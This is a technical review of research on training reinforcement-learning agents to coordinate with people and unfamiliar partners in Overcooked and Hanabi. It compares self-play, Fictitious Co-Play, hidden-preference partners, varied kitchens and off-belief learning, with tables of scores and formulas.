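In Coordination Ring, the clone-trained agent stuck to one direction less than the self-play and PBT agents did. It tended to adapt to the direction the person had chosen when it was carrying onions, but when it was carrying a dish to collect a soup, it kept trying to take the shorter path even if the person was standing in it.

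The researchers noticed a smaller, very specific habit in Cramped Room. After picking up a soup, the self-play and PBT agents always went right and then down to the serving area, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking that route and they could have gone down and then right instead. People learned to keep out of that corner, but the proxy could not learn, so it would have kept blocking the agents whenever its usual behaviour took it there.

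Some of these habits are more clearly arbitrary conventions than others. The delivery route is the clearest case, since two routes did the same job and the agents stuck to one. The direction of travel round the ring is similar. The use of the top pot is harder to classify. If every training run ends with the same pot, the choice is probably not arbitrary, and the agents may simply have had little practice with the other one.

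### Wider exposure as a rival explanation

The clone-trained agent had two advantages over the self-play agent: its practice partner resembled a person and behaved erratically. A clone hesitates, wanders off and makes random moves when it is stuck, so an agent that trains with it sees many more situations. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that this variety, not the resemblance to people, accounts for the whole improvement.

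They consider this unlikely, for two reasons. PBT is supposed to make agents more robust than self-play does, but it had the same trouble with the proxy. The planners, which can plan for any situation, also showed the same broad trend. The researchers still concede that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost points.

The argument from PBT is weak. The population had only three agents, all with the same network design, and they trained with one another throughout. The mutations changed how the agents learned but did not directly make them play differently. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, note that populations of this kind tend to settle on overly specific strategies in collaborative games. If the three agents ended up with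 similar routines, PBT never provided the variety that the rival explanation concerns.

The planners are better evidence, since lack of practice can't explain their losses and knowing the exact proxy improved the score. So a wrong idea of the partner can lower the score on its own. But this doesn't show that the clone-trained agent improved for the same reason. The planner that relied on the training clone, the closest parallel to that agent, did terribly.

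A more direct test would train an agent with a partner that is as erratic as the clone but doesn't imitate anyone. If that agent did as well with the proxy as the agent trained with the clone, the human data would have contributed only variety. Carroll and colleagues seem to have run a similar experiment. A reviewer thanked them for a comparison, described in their reply to the reviews, between their method and "noisy optimality", in which the partner mostly makes good moves and sometimes makes mistakes. The published paper does not include the result.

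Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the effect of exposure without any human data. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and then ten more whose practice games could start partway through. Ten times during training, they had the agents play with one another and saved every tenth game state as a starting position. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, but it had to continue from positions that other agents' play had produced. The gap in the table is the self-play score minus the cross-play score.

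| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap | Gap with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes largely from unfamiliar situations and only in small part from incompatible conventions. Their results support this for Forced Coordination, where varied starting situations removed almost 90% of the gap. But they removed only a little over half of it in Counter Circuit, and 40% in Coordination Ring, where the agents' fixed directions of travel had first drawn attention to conventions. The cross-play score in Coordination Ring still doubled, to 198. All ten agents also drew their starting situations from one shared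 pool, which may have made their habits more alike.

The size of the gap also depends on the program. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that ordinary self-play agents in Cramped Room scored 253 points in self-play and 187 in cross-play, a gap of 66, while Gessler and colleagues found almost none in that layout. In Coordination Ring, the paper's figures are 287 and 41.

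These partners were other self-play agents, not clones of people, and the difference matters most in Asymmetric Advantages. Gessler and colleagues' agents had no gap there, but in Nestorov's rerun the PBT agents lost 115 points with the proxy in that kitchen, at least 62 of them avoidable. The comparison is loose because the two programs differ, but it fits the top-pot explanation. If all self-play agents use the same pot, they will work together perfectly but still leave a person's soup sitting in the other one. Pairing them with a human proxy can reveal this shared habit, which cross-play can't detect.

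Knott and colleagues trained agents with human models as partners in four new kitchens, starting practice games from varied situations taken from recordings of people. They measured the effect by the agents' average score with 20 unfamiliar human models, ten of them clones and ten hand-built planners, and by short tests with an obvious right answer. In one test, a dish the agent needs is on the counter. In another, the partner stands still and the agent must do the whole job.

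The varied starts made the agents noticeably better at the short tests. The average score with the unfamiliar partners stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with the hand-built models. This counts against a simple version of the rival explanation, since wider exposure did not raise scores with human-like partners. But all of these agents were already training with human models, so they may already have had most of the useful variety. The study didn't pair the proxy with plain self-play agents trained from varied starts, which is the test that would answer the question about 2019.

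Practice with a clone, even one that played erratically, also left agents unprepared for fairly ordinary changes to the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including a clone-trained one. When they left dishes on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again.

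Strouse and colleagues later trained an agent with a varied set of artificial partners and no human data. It scored higher than their clone-trained agent when paired with unfamiliar agents and with people.

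## Experiments that change the training partners or the kitchens

The 2019 comparison didn't establish whether training with the clone helped because the clone resembled a person or because it behaved erratically. Later researchers changed the training in other ways, mostly without human data, and tested how well the resulting agents played with human proxies and other unfamiliar partners.

When two agents, $A$ and $B$, play with the same proxy $H$, the difference between their scores has a clear meaning even if nobody has trained a gold standard. A best response to $H$ earns the same in both cases, so it cancels out:

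$$\left[J(BR(H),H) - J(A,H)\right] - \left[J(BR(H),H) - J(B,H)\right] = J(B,H) - J(A,H)$$

If $B$ scores 50 points more than $A$, $B$'s shortfall against best response is 50 points smaller than $A$'s. The comparison doesn't measure $B$'s remaining shortfall.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues replaced the single practice partner with a large pool of artificial ones. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, works as follows.

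1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from its own random starting point.
2. Save copies of every agent along the way and keep three: the untrained agent from the very start, the copy whose score came closest to half the final score, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 copies.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning. Each episode pairs it with a random member of the pool, and only the new agent learns.

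The new agent therefore learns an approximate best response to the pool as a whole. If the frozen copies are $h_1, \dots, h_{96}$, its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96} J(\pi, h_i).$$

The separate training runs should produce different conventions, and the three copies of each agent differ in skill. In the ring-shaped corridor, some partners may circle clockwise and others anticlockwise, while the untrained ones move in no consistent direction. No fixed habit suits all of them, so the new agent can do better by watching its partner and adapting to it. Its network's memory of earlier steps in the episode makes this possible.

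To find out which part of the pool mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained three variants of the agent. The first trained only with partners that had finished training. The second trained with partners whose networks also differed in size and in whether they had a memory. The third combined both changes. The learning algorithm, the new agent's network and the five kitchens stayed the same. The table shows the number of soups served per 540-step episode, averaged across the five kitchens and five training runs.

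| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Finished partners only | Varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the less skilled copies, the agent served 5.9 fewer soups with the human proxy, a loss of about 118 points. Having only 32 partners instead of 96 can't explain this loss, because when Strouse and colleagues shrank the full method to four self-play agents with three copies each, the agent still served 8.4 soups with the proxy. So 12 partners of mixed skill prepared the agent much better than 32 experts did. Adding self-play agents beyond 32 made little difference, and an agent trained with a pool built from 128 of them served only 10.8 soups.

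This result bears on the dispute about why self-play agents fail. Thirty-two finished agents from separate runs should already include choices of direction, route and pot both like and unlike people's, so an agent trained with all of them should have had little trouble with arbitrary conventions. It still did badly with the proxy, so much of its remaining shortfall must have come from never having trained with a slow, idle or clumsy partner. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely move, and training with finished self-play agents would hardly prepare an agent for that.

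The ablation, however, doesn't fully separate skill from conventions. A half-trained agent may follow habits it later drops, so adding half-trained copies could have added conventions as well as mistakes. Varied networks also raised the score from 4.7 to 7.0 when all the partners were fully trained. Those networks may have produced different conventions, or just some weaker players.

Strouse and colleagues also trained a population of 32 agents together, with all of them learning. These agents did significantly better than self-play agents. The three-agent populations of 2019 had not, and Strouse and colleagues suspect those populations were too small to stay varied.

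### Why artificial partners beat a clone

Fictitious Co-Play outperformed the clone-trained agent both with the human proxy and with people, although only the clone-trained agent had trained with an imitation of a person. The clone-trained agent still outperformed the self-play agent, as it had in 2019.

The small data set probably contributed. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, compared with the 12 to 17 that Carroll and colleagues kept, and split them between the training clone and the proxy. Each model therefore learned a kitchen from the equivalent of two and a half games. A clone fitted to so little play can reflect the habits of only a few people, and the proxy, fitted to the other games, may have reflected different habits. An agent trained as a best response to the clone could then play poorly with the proxy.

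Despite the small data set, the clones scored higher than the 2019 clones in three kitchens, though lower in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. But a clone can score well and still expose its training partner to only a narrow range of play. Strouse and colleagues measured how evenly players used the pots in two-pot kitchens during games with people. The two pots' shares of use differed by 0.14 for people and 0.11 for Fictitious Co-Play. All the other agents strongly preferred one pot, including the clone-trained agent, which in 2019 had appeared to use both.

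The comparison also changed both the number of training partners and whether they were human-like. The clone-trained agent practised with one human-like partner, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent practised with 96 artificial ones. The result therefore shows that a varied pool can train an agent better than one clone made from little data, but not that human data adds nothing. Strouse and colleagues cite Knott and colleagues' finding that practice with several clones makes agents more robust, and they suggest combining human-like partners with varied ones.

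A proxy made from two or three games is also an uncertain test of an agent. If the proxy plays erratically, agents that trained with erratic partners, as Fictitious Co-Play did, will do better with it. The result with people makes it unlikely that this explains Fictitious Co-Play's whole advantage.

### Partners with preferences of their own

Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool tries to maximize the game's score, and the partners differ only in method and skill. People may have other goals. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show the consequences of this difference.

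In this kitchen, a soup made of three onions is worth the same number of points as one made of three tomatoes, and a mixed soup is worth none. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better choice. When Yu and colleagues ran Fictitious Co-Play there, every partner in the pool settled on onion soup, so the final agent never trained with anyone who cooked with tomatoes. When a person began filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

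More runs of self-play, or more copies from each run, would probably not fix this. A half-trained cook who wants onion soup is still a cook who wants onion soup. Yu and colleagues instead gave some of the partners preferences of their own, in a method they call *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*. A partner's private reward is a weighted sum of events in the kitchen:

$$R_w = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, such as somebody putting a tomato in a pot, and $w_k$ is how much that event adds to or subtracts from the partner's reward. The program draws each weight at random from a short list, such as −10, 0 and 10 for putting a tomato in a pot. The game's own score is one of the terms, and its weight can be zero, so the score doesn't count toward some partners' reward.

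Each such partner trains alongside a teammate rewarded only for the score. Yu and colleagues trained 36 of these partners and kept the 18 whose play differed most in how often each event occurred. They added 18 partners rewarded only for the score (six agents, each at three stages of training), then trained the final agent with the whole pool.

They compared this with Fictitious Co-Play and with *maximum-entropy population training*, a variant that rewards the partners during training for spreading their choices over more actions as a group. Every method used a pool of 36 partners and trained the final agent for the same amount. In the table, the paired scores are for the agent's two starting positions, and the tomato score averages the two.

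| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum-entropy population | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, Asymmetric Advantages | 283 / 204 | 292 / 203 | 300 / 217 |
| Clone, Coordination Ring | 161 / 161 | 162 / 164 | 160 / 161 |
| Clone, Counter Circuit | 96 / 93 | 109 / 111 | 107 / 107 |
| Script that only adds tomatoes, Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 278 |

With the clones, training with hidden preferences brought a small gain in Asymmetric Advantages and no gain over the maximum-entropy population in the other kitchens. The entropy bonus clearly helped only in Counter Circuit. But with a hand-written partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the agent trained with hidden preferences scored more than ten times as much as the others.

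The clones could not have revealed this weakness, because Yu and colleagues used the human models that Carroll and colleagues had released, which were trained on games where onions were the only ingredient. A human proxy can test an agent only against habits that appear in the recordings it was trained on.

The tomato script is an extreme partner, though, and it tested a kind of preference the researchers had anticipated, since they had included a liking for tomatoes among the preferences they sampled. They did check that the script played differently from every partner in the pool. The difference was smaller with a second script, which spent half its time adding tomatoes and half trying to deliver soup, at 235 points against 178 for Fictitious Co-Play.

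Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some private reward exists under which that policy is part of an equilibrium, so a rich enough set of rewards could generate any partner who doesn't adapt. The proof doesn't cover partners who do adapt, such as a person who switches to onions after watching the agent. The method also searches only a short list of events that the researchers wrote by hand, which is a small part of the space the proof covers.

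Adding more partners could even lower scores. When Yu and colleagues skipped the selection step and kept all 36 partners with hidden preferences, the pool grew from 36 to 54. The score with the clone fell from 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from 107 to between 80 and 89 in Counter Circuit. They attribute the drops to near-duplicate partners, which took up practice time without adding anything new.

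Their figures are also a reason for caution when comparing scores between papers. The best scores previously reported with these clones were 141 and 85 in the two positions of Asymmetric Advantages. Yu and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play reached 283 and 204. In that kitchen, changing the implementation affected scores far more than the choice among the methods in the table. The new results also raise the lower limit on what a best response to the clone can earn to about 300 points in one position and 217 in the other, apart from sampling error. Estimates of the shortfall based on weaker agents were therefore probably much too small.

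### Self-play across many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept self-play but trained their agents in a huge range of generated kitchens instead of a single one. This comes close to a direct test of wider exposure, the rival explanation of the 2019 results.

Jha and colleagues began with a simpler game. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares, and each must step onto a different square. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players. "Red goes up, blue goes down" then works as well as the reverse, and self-play agents from separate runs score badly together. The researchers trained other agents on versions where the players and squares could be anywhere, except the fixed one. When these agents played the fixed version with partners from separate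 runs, they scored 0.931. A player who responded perfectly to either convention would score 0.955.

When the squares can be anywhere, a rule such as "take the nearer square" is useful in almost every layout, while a habit such as "red goes up" is no use. Agents from separate training runs may well learn the same rule because it follows from the task. In the fixed version that rule leaves a tie, so the agents probably also learned to respond to their partner's first moves. Agents whose networks had no memory failed to learn the task at all.

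The method did less well in a game with more ways to succeed. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares and rewarded players for taking either both green squares or both pink ones. In the fixed version of this game, the agents with varied training scored 0.404 together, still more than Fictitious Co-Play agents (0.251) and ordinary self-play agents (0.083), which had trained in that exact version.

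For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything else and puts the onions, dishes, pots and serving areas in new places. It sometimes also turns the kitchen on its side. The program makes sure at least one of each item is within reach, so the players can always complete the task. It can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens, and it rejects any that match the five originals.

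Every method received three billion steps of training, and the researchers trained six agents of each type. They trained the comparison methods separately in each standard kitchen. These were ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its moves. The agents trained in varied kitchens had never seen the standard ones, so both the partner and the kitchen were new to them in testing.

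They nevertheless had the highest cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens, with an average of 130.5 points. A further 100 million steps of self-play in the test kitchen raised their scores there but lowered them in other kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which had practised with many partners but in only one kitchen, scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens.

Cross-play within one method can't detect a habit that all its agents share, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. They treated the choice of method as a game in which players gradually switch to whichever method scores best against the current mix. The players moved towards training in varied kitchens, with or without the extra training in one kitchen. This is useful evidence, but the game favours a method whose agents work very well with each other, because its score rises as more players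 adopt it.

The experiment shows that agents can get better at working with strangers without training with varied partners. It doesn't settle whether self-play normally fails because of unfamiliar situations or arbitrary conventions, since a new kitchen both creates unfamiliar situations and disrupts any habit that depends on the map.

Jha and colleagues also tried to add partner variety by training E3T agents across generated kitchens, but cross-play in the standard kitchens fell to 28.2 points. During training, these agents earned only about half the reward of the agents without random partners. Jha and colleagues suspect that the extra noise required a larger network and longer training, so this result is only weak evidence that partner variety and kitchen variety conflict.

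### Varying partners and kitchens together

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that combining varied partners with varied kitchens worked. The method is in effect Fictitious Co-Play with changing kitchens. The researchers first trained eight self-play agents across generated kitchens. They then saved frozen copies of six of them at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, and used these copies as practice partners for a new agent, which also trained in a wide range of kitchens.

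While it learned to cook, the new agent also had to predict the state of the kitchen one step later, given its own action. That state depends on what the partner does too, so a good prediction requires some idea of the partner's intentions.

The researchers first tried the method in a foraging game with two goals. Both players must reach the same goal and stay there, so two strangers have to make the same choice, as in the lever game. Agents trained by self-play with goals in many places did well in new locations as long as the partner was familiar. Their score dropped with an unfamiliar partner, and when the locations were also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by the combined method.

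Varying the surroundings alone had therefore left the agents with conventions that strangers didn't share. The lever game suggests why. Moving the goals changes which one is easier to reach, and that often determines which one the agents choose. But when two choices are about equally good, self-play can still settle on either, and nothing in the next layout corrects that choice.

Self-play agents trained across a vast number of generated kitchens also kept the habit that Carroll and colleagues noticed in 2019 of preferring one direction around the kitchen. The researchers put several of these agents in the same situation in Coordination Ring, in the bottom left corner, facing up and holding an onion. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

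In cross-play, the combined method had the highest average score in the five standard kitchens, even though it had never trained in them and most of the other methods had. In 100 generated kitchens, it also beat training with varied kitchens alone. It did better than the other methods when paired with human proxies in the standard kitchens, and also when paired with people. The paper charts the cross-play and proxy scores but doesn't print the values.

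All the methods were tested with the same proxies, so the higher average does mean a smaller shortfall. It is less clear which part of the combined method produced the gain. Compared with training in varied kitchens alone, the method added a pool of partners, the training needed to create that pool, and the prediction task. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play performance, so part of the advantage comes from how the agent learns about its partner, not only from how many partners it trains with.

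The trained agents seemed to judge how skilled their partners were. A simple classifier could predict from an agent's internal activity whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the classifier grew more accurate as the episode went on. In one situation, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, apparently expecting the partner to bring another. With a poor partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself.

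The paper also measures how much the partners in different pools disagree. For each situation $s$, it compares the average of the partners' action probabilities, $\bar{\pi}$, with the individual policies:

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of partners, and $a$ runs over the possible actions. $D(s)$ is zero if all the partners behave alike and grows the more they disagree. The average $D(s)$ was 0.299 for the combined method, 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for maximum-entropy populations and 0.429 for CoMeDi, a method designed to push partners towards different conventions.

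The combined method thus had the least varied partners by this measure and the best results. CoMeDi's partners disagreed the most, but its agents scored lower with the human proxies. Disagreement between partners is evidently not enough for good results, though this comparison doesn't show how much it matters, because the methods also differ in other ways. The average can also hide pairs of partners that barely differ, such as two of the maximum-entropy partners in Forced Coordination, which were almost identical (a score of 0.005).

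### Human data, varied partners or varied tasks

Researchers who favour human data can point to the tomato kitchen, where nothing in the rules implies that a person will want the less efficient soup. An agent has to learn this from people or from a designer who thought of it. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other without human data, may produce poor partners if the game's reward is a poor guide to how people approach a task. The weakness of using human data so far has been the clones, because each is built from only a few games and an agent usually trains with just one clone. A new kitchen may also require new recordings.

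Training with varied partners can prepare an agent to play with people without recordings of human play, and it has worked better than training with a clone in a direct comparison. The agent also learns to adapt, which it has little need to do with a single fixed partner. But a pool of partners contains only the kinds of variety that its designers knew how to produce, whether through random starting points, unfinished training or a list of preferences. This method also takes a lot of computation. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps and warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool. For an unfamiliar kitchen, researchers would have to train a new pool and a new agent.

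Training across varied tasks avoids that repetition and needs neither recordings nor a pool of partners. It does need a program that can generate endless solvable tasks with the same rules, which is much easier to write for a small grid than for a real kitchen. It can also leave ties unbroken, as in the foraging game. The approach is compatible with the others, and the combined method uses varied partners to deal with the conventions that remain.

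The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can predict what people will do without observing them. Results with clones in the onion-only kitchens suggest that they mostly can, since agents that never trained on human data have beaten the clone-trained agent. But those kitchens leave little room for personal preference, and the clones were trained only on games played in them. A fairer comparison would train one agent with dozens of clones of different people and another with the same number of artificial partners, in the same kitchens and for the same number of steps. The human proxies used to test both agents would have to be based on people whose games neither agent had used, playing in kitchens where they could reasonably have different preferences.

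## Hanabi agents paired with clones of experienced players

In Overcooked, a low score with a human proxy can come from clashing habits or from situations the agent never practised, and the two are hard to tell apart. Conventions are easier to see in Hanabi because the rules fix the literal content of every hint. If players reliably act on more than that content, the extra meaning must come from what they assume about their partner.

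### Meaning beyond the literal hint

Even a beginner may take a hint about a single red card to mean that the card is playable, but self-play can produce codes that are much harder to guess. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) trained Hanabi agents that averaged 23.92 points with their own copies under the strict scoring rule. When one agent hinted red or yellow, its partner played its newest card next more than 80% of the time. The code is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, and a single hint is enough to get it played. All of the study's best agents used two colours this way.

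Foerster and colleagues also estimated how much the agents told each other through such codes. The agents were about 40% less uncertain about their own cards when they considered what their partner's choices revealed than when they relied only on hints and card counting. A partner who doesn't know the code misses this information and may draw a wrong conclusion. For example, a person who hears "red" might play the red card, lose a life and leave the playable card in their hand.

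### The challenge and its proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues built their human proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. The players were good, averaging 23.09 points with two players and 22.94 with three. They all used the H-Group conventions, a system that a community of players publishes and teaches.

Many of these conventions depend on the *chop*, the rightmost unhinted card in a player's hand. A player with nothing better to do discards the chop, so the partner knows which card is at risk of being discarded. If a hint includes the chop, the player has to work out whether it means "keep this card" or "play this card". Any other hint means "play the leftmost newly hinted card".

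Behaviour cloning gave Dizdarević and colleagues models that predicted human moves well but sometimes made disastrous mistakes. They therefore refined each clone by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

Training makes $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which rewards a higher score. The penalty compares the refined policy $\pi_\theta$ with the frozen clone, given everything the player has seen so far, $\tau$:

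$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tau)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the refined policy gives little probability to a move the clone often makes. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. $\lambda$ was 0.3 and 0.2 for the two proxies that play two-player games, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the two that play three-player games.

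| | Two players, clones | Two players, proxies | Three players, clones | Three players, proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with own copies | 19.0 to 19.6 | 22.6 to 23.0 | 5.2 to 7.3 | 20.9 to 21.2 |
| Games that scored zero | 11% to 18% | 0.04% to 0.1% | 66% to 76% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Human moves predicted correctly, on average | 67% | 63% | 51% | 44% |

The refinement almost eliminated games with a score of zero, but it lowered prediction accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. This seems reasonable for a test partner, since a partner that often loses all three lives by itself would make differences between the agents under test hard to see. But the refinement also means that the proxies' behavior comes partly from self-play.

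Dizdarević and colleagues refined another two-player clone eight times with different values of $\lambda$ to see how much the penalty matters. Without any penalty, the agent scored higher with a copy of itself than the original clone did, but it played badly with that clone and predicted only 33% of human moves, down from 67%. Self-play had replaced the human conventions even though training began with them. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the agent still predicted 67% of human moves, but it scored zero in 113 of its 5,000 games. The best score with a copy, 23.42, came at $\lambda = 0.13$.

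### Results

The table shows the scores that Dizdarević and colleagues published in 2025. Each agent played 1,000 games with the hosted proxies in each setting, except the language model, which played 100. The public leaderboard adds new entries automatically, so other agents may have scored higher since.

The three agents described as "small-data" or "clone-trained" used the 3,079 released games. In each setting, 1,000 of these games were used for training and the rest for checking the fit.

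| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Clone-trained agent | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Small-data clone, refined with the penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
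| Language model, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| Language model | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Small-data clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *For comparison:* proxies together | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |
| *For comparison:* agent trained with a clone of all the games | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |

Several means are far below the medians because a team that loses its third life scores zero. In two-player games with the proxies, the other-play agent usually played quite well, with a median of 19, but its mean was only 13.91. About three in ten of its games must have ended at zero if the rest averaged 20 points.

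The language model that was given the conventions had a mean score of 9.91 in two-player games but a median of zero. At least half of its games therefore scored nothing, and the rest must have averaged about 20 points or more, so hardly any scored close to the mean. The off-belief learning agent's mean and median were only a point apart, which suggests that it rarely lost a whole game to a misunderstanding.

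### Working out the split

Dizdarević and colleagues do not report what their self-play agent scored with its own copy. It scored 10.16 with the human proxies, and the maximum score is 25, so its score with its own copy can be at most 14.84 points higher.

The two proxies scored 22.55 and 22.97 with their own copies, an average of 22.76. A best response to each proxy must score at least as well as that proxy's copy, so best responses would average at least 22.76. The self-play agents scored 10.16 with the proxies, which is at least $22.76 - 10.16 = 12.60$ points short of a best response. The proxies' limits account for at most $25 - 22.76 = 2.24$ points of the gap between 10.16 and a perfect 25, so the agents' shortfall makes up at least about 85% of that gap.

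An entrant has to play with both proxies, and one agent may not be the best partner for both. The agent trained with a clone built from all the games played with both and scored 22.59. Using that score would lower the minimum shortfall only slightly, to 12.43.

An earlier experiment allows the same calculation with a known self-play score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (*Off-Belief Learning*, 2021) trained a clone on 240,954 two-player games from another website, Board Game Arena. They paired it with the self-play agents from the other-play experiment, which average 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves.

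| | hanab.live proxies | Board Game Arena clone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent with its own copy | at most 25 | 23.97 |
| Proxy or clone with its own copy | 22.76 | 21.01 |
| Self-play agent with the proxy or clone | 10.16 | 0.83 |
| Partner's limits | at most 2.24 | at most 2.96 |
| Shortfall against best response | at least 12.60 | at least 20.18 |

With the Board Game Arena clone, the shortfall makes up at least 87% of the gap. So in both cases, another agent could have scored most of the lost points. By contrast, in the Overcooked rerun, the proxy's limits could explain up to almost half of the loss in one kitchen.

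The two self-play scores, 10.16 and 0.83, are harder to compare. Only the hanab.live proxies had been refined to avoid disasters, and the self-play agents used different algorithms and networks. The score of 10.16 also comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced codes that suited the proxies better or worse.

### How off-belief learning works

Off-belief learning controls what an agent may conclude from its partner's past moves. During training, the agent assumes that everyone has so far followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$, and that from now on everyone will follow the new policy it is learning, $\pi_1$. It chooses the action with the highest value under these two assumptions:

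$$Q(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)}\left[R(\tau, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right]$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done, $\tau$ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, that fits $\tau^i$, and $\tau'$ is the history after action $a$. $R$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected reward from then on if everyone follows $\pi_1$.

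For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues carried this out as follows.

1. Let $\pi_0$ choose its actions completely at random.
2. Record games played by $\pi_0$, and train a *belief model* to predict a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen.
3. Start training $\pi_1$. At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the belief model deals it an imaginary hand that fits everything it has seen.
4. Apply the action to this imaginary game, let the partner reply using $\pi_1$, and use the result to update the estimated value of the action.
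5. When training has finished, use $\pi_1$ as the new $\pi_0$ and repeat from step 2.

The random start removes conventions because a random player is as likely to hint red when the red card is playable as when it isn't. The partner therefore learns from the hint only which cards are red. The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to make good use of that information later. Hu and colleagues call the result a *grounded* policy.

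A small game illustrates the idea. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or quit and receive 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and receive half a point.

Self-play agents use the light as a code, but in some runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog. Agents from different runs therefore score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest when paired. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so using it earns only the half point he gets for not guessing. Removing the barrier earns $10 - 5 = 5$ points, and agents from every run choose it. An agent trained only to play well with a random partner would quit for 1 point, because showing Bob the pet doesn't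 help if he then acts at random.

Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given $\pi_0$, provided players take turns and choose among actions with a fixed amount of randomness. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, each action's value depends only on the fixed beliefs about the past. Those values determine the values on the turn before, and so on. Independent runs should therefore learn the same policy, and the designer doesn't have to supply the game's symmetries, which other-play requires. The method would not help in the lever game, where both players choose at once and have no past move to interpret.

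The grounded policy averaged 20.92 points when paired with a copy of itself. It knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played, and it could often play the others safely, such as a 1 early in the game.

Repeating the method brings conventions back in a controlled way. The grounded agent hints colour or rank first, depending on which is more likely to reveal a playable card to its partner. At the next level, the belief model learns this pattern, so the agent can infer more from a hint than its literal content. That agent's habits then shape the beliefs at the following level.

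| Agent | With its own copy | With separately trained agents of the same type | With the Board Game Arena clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
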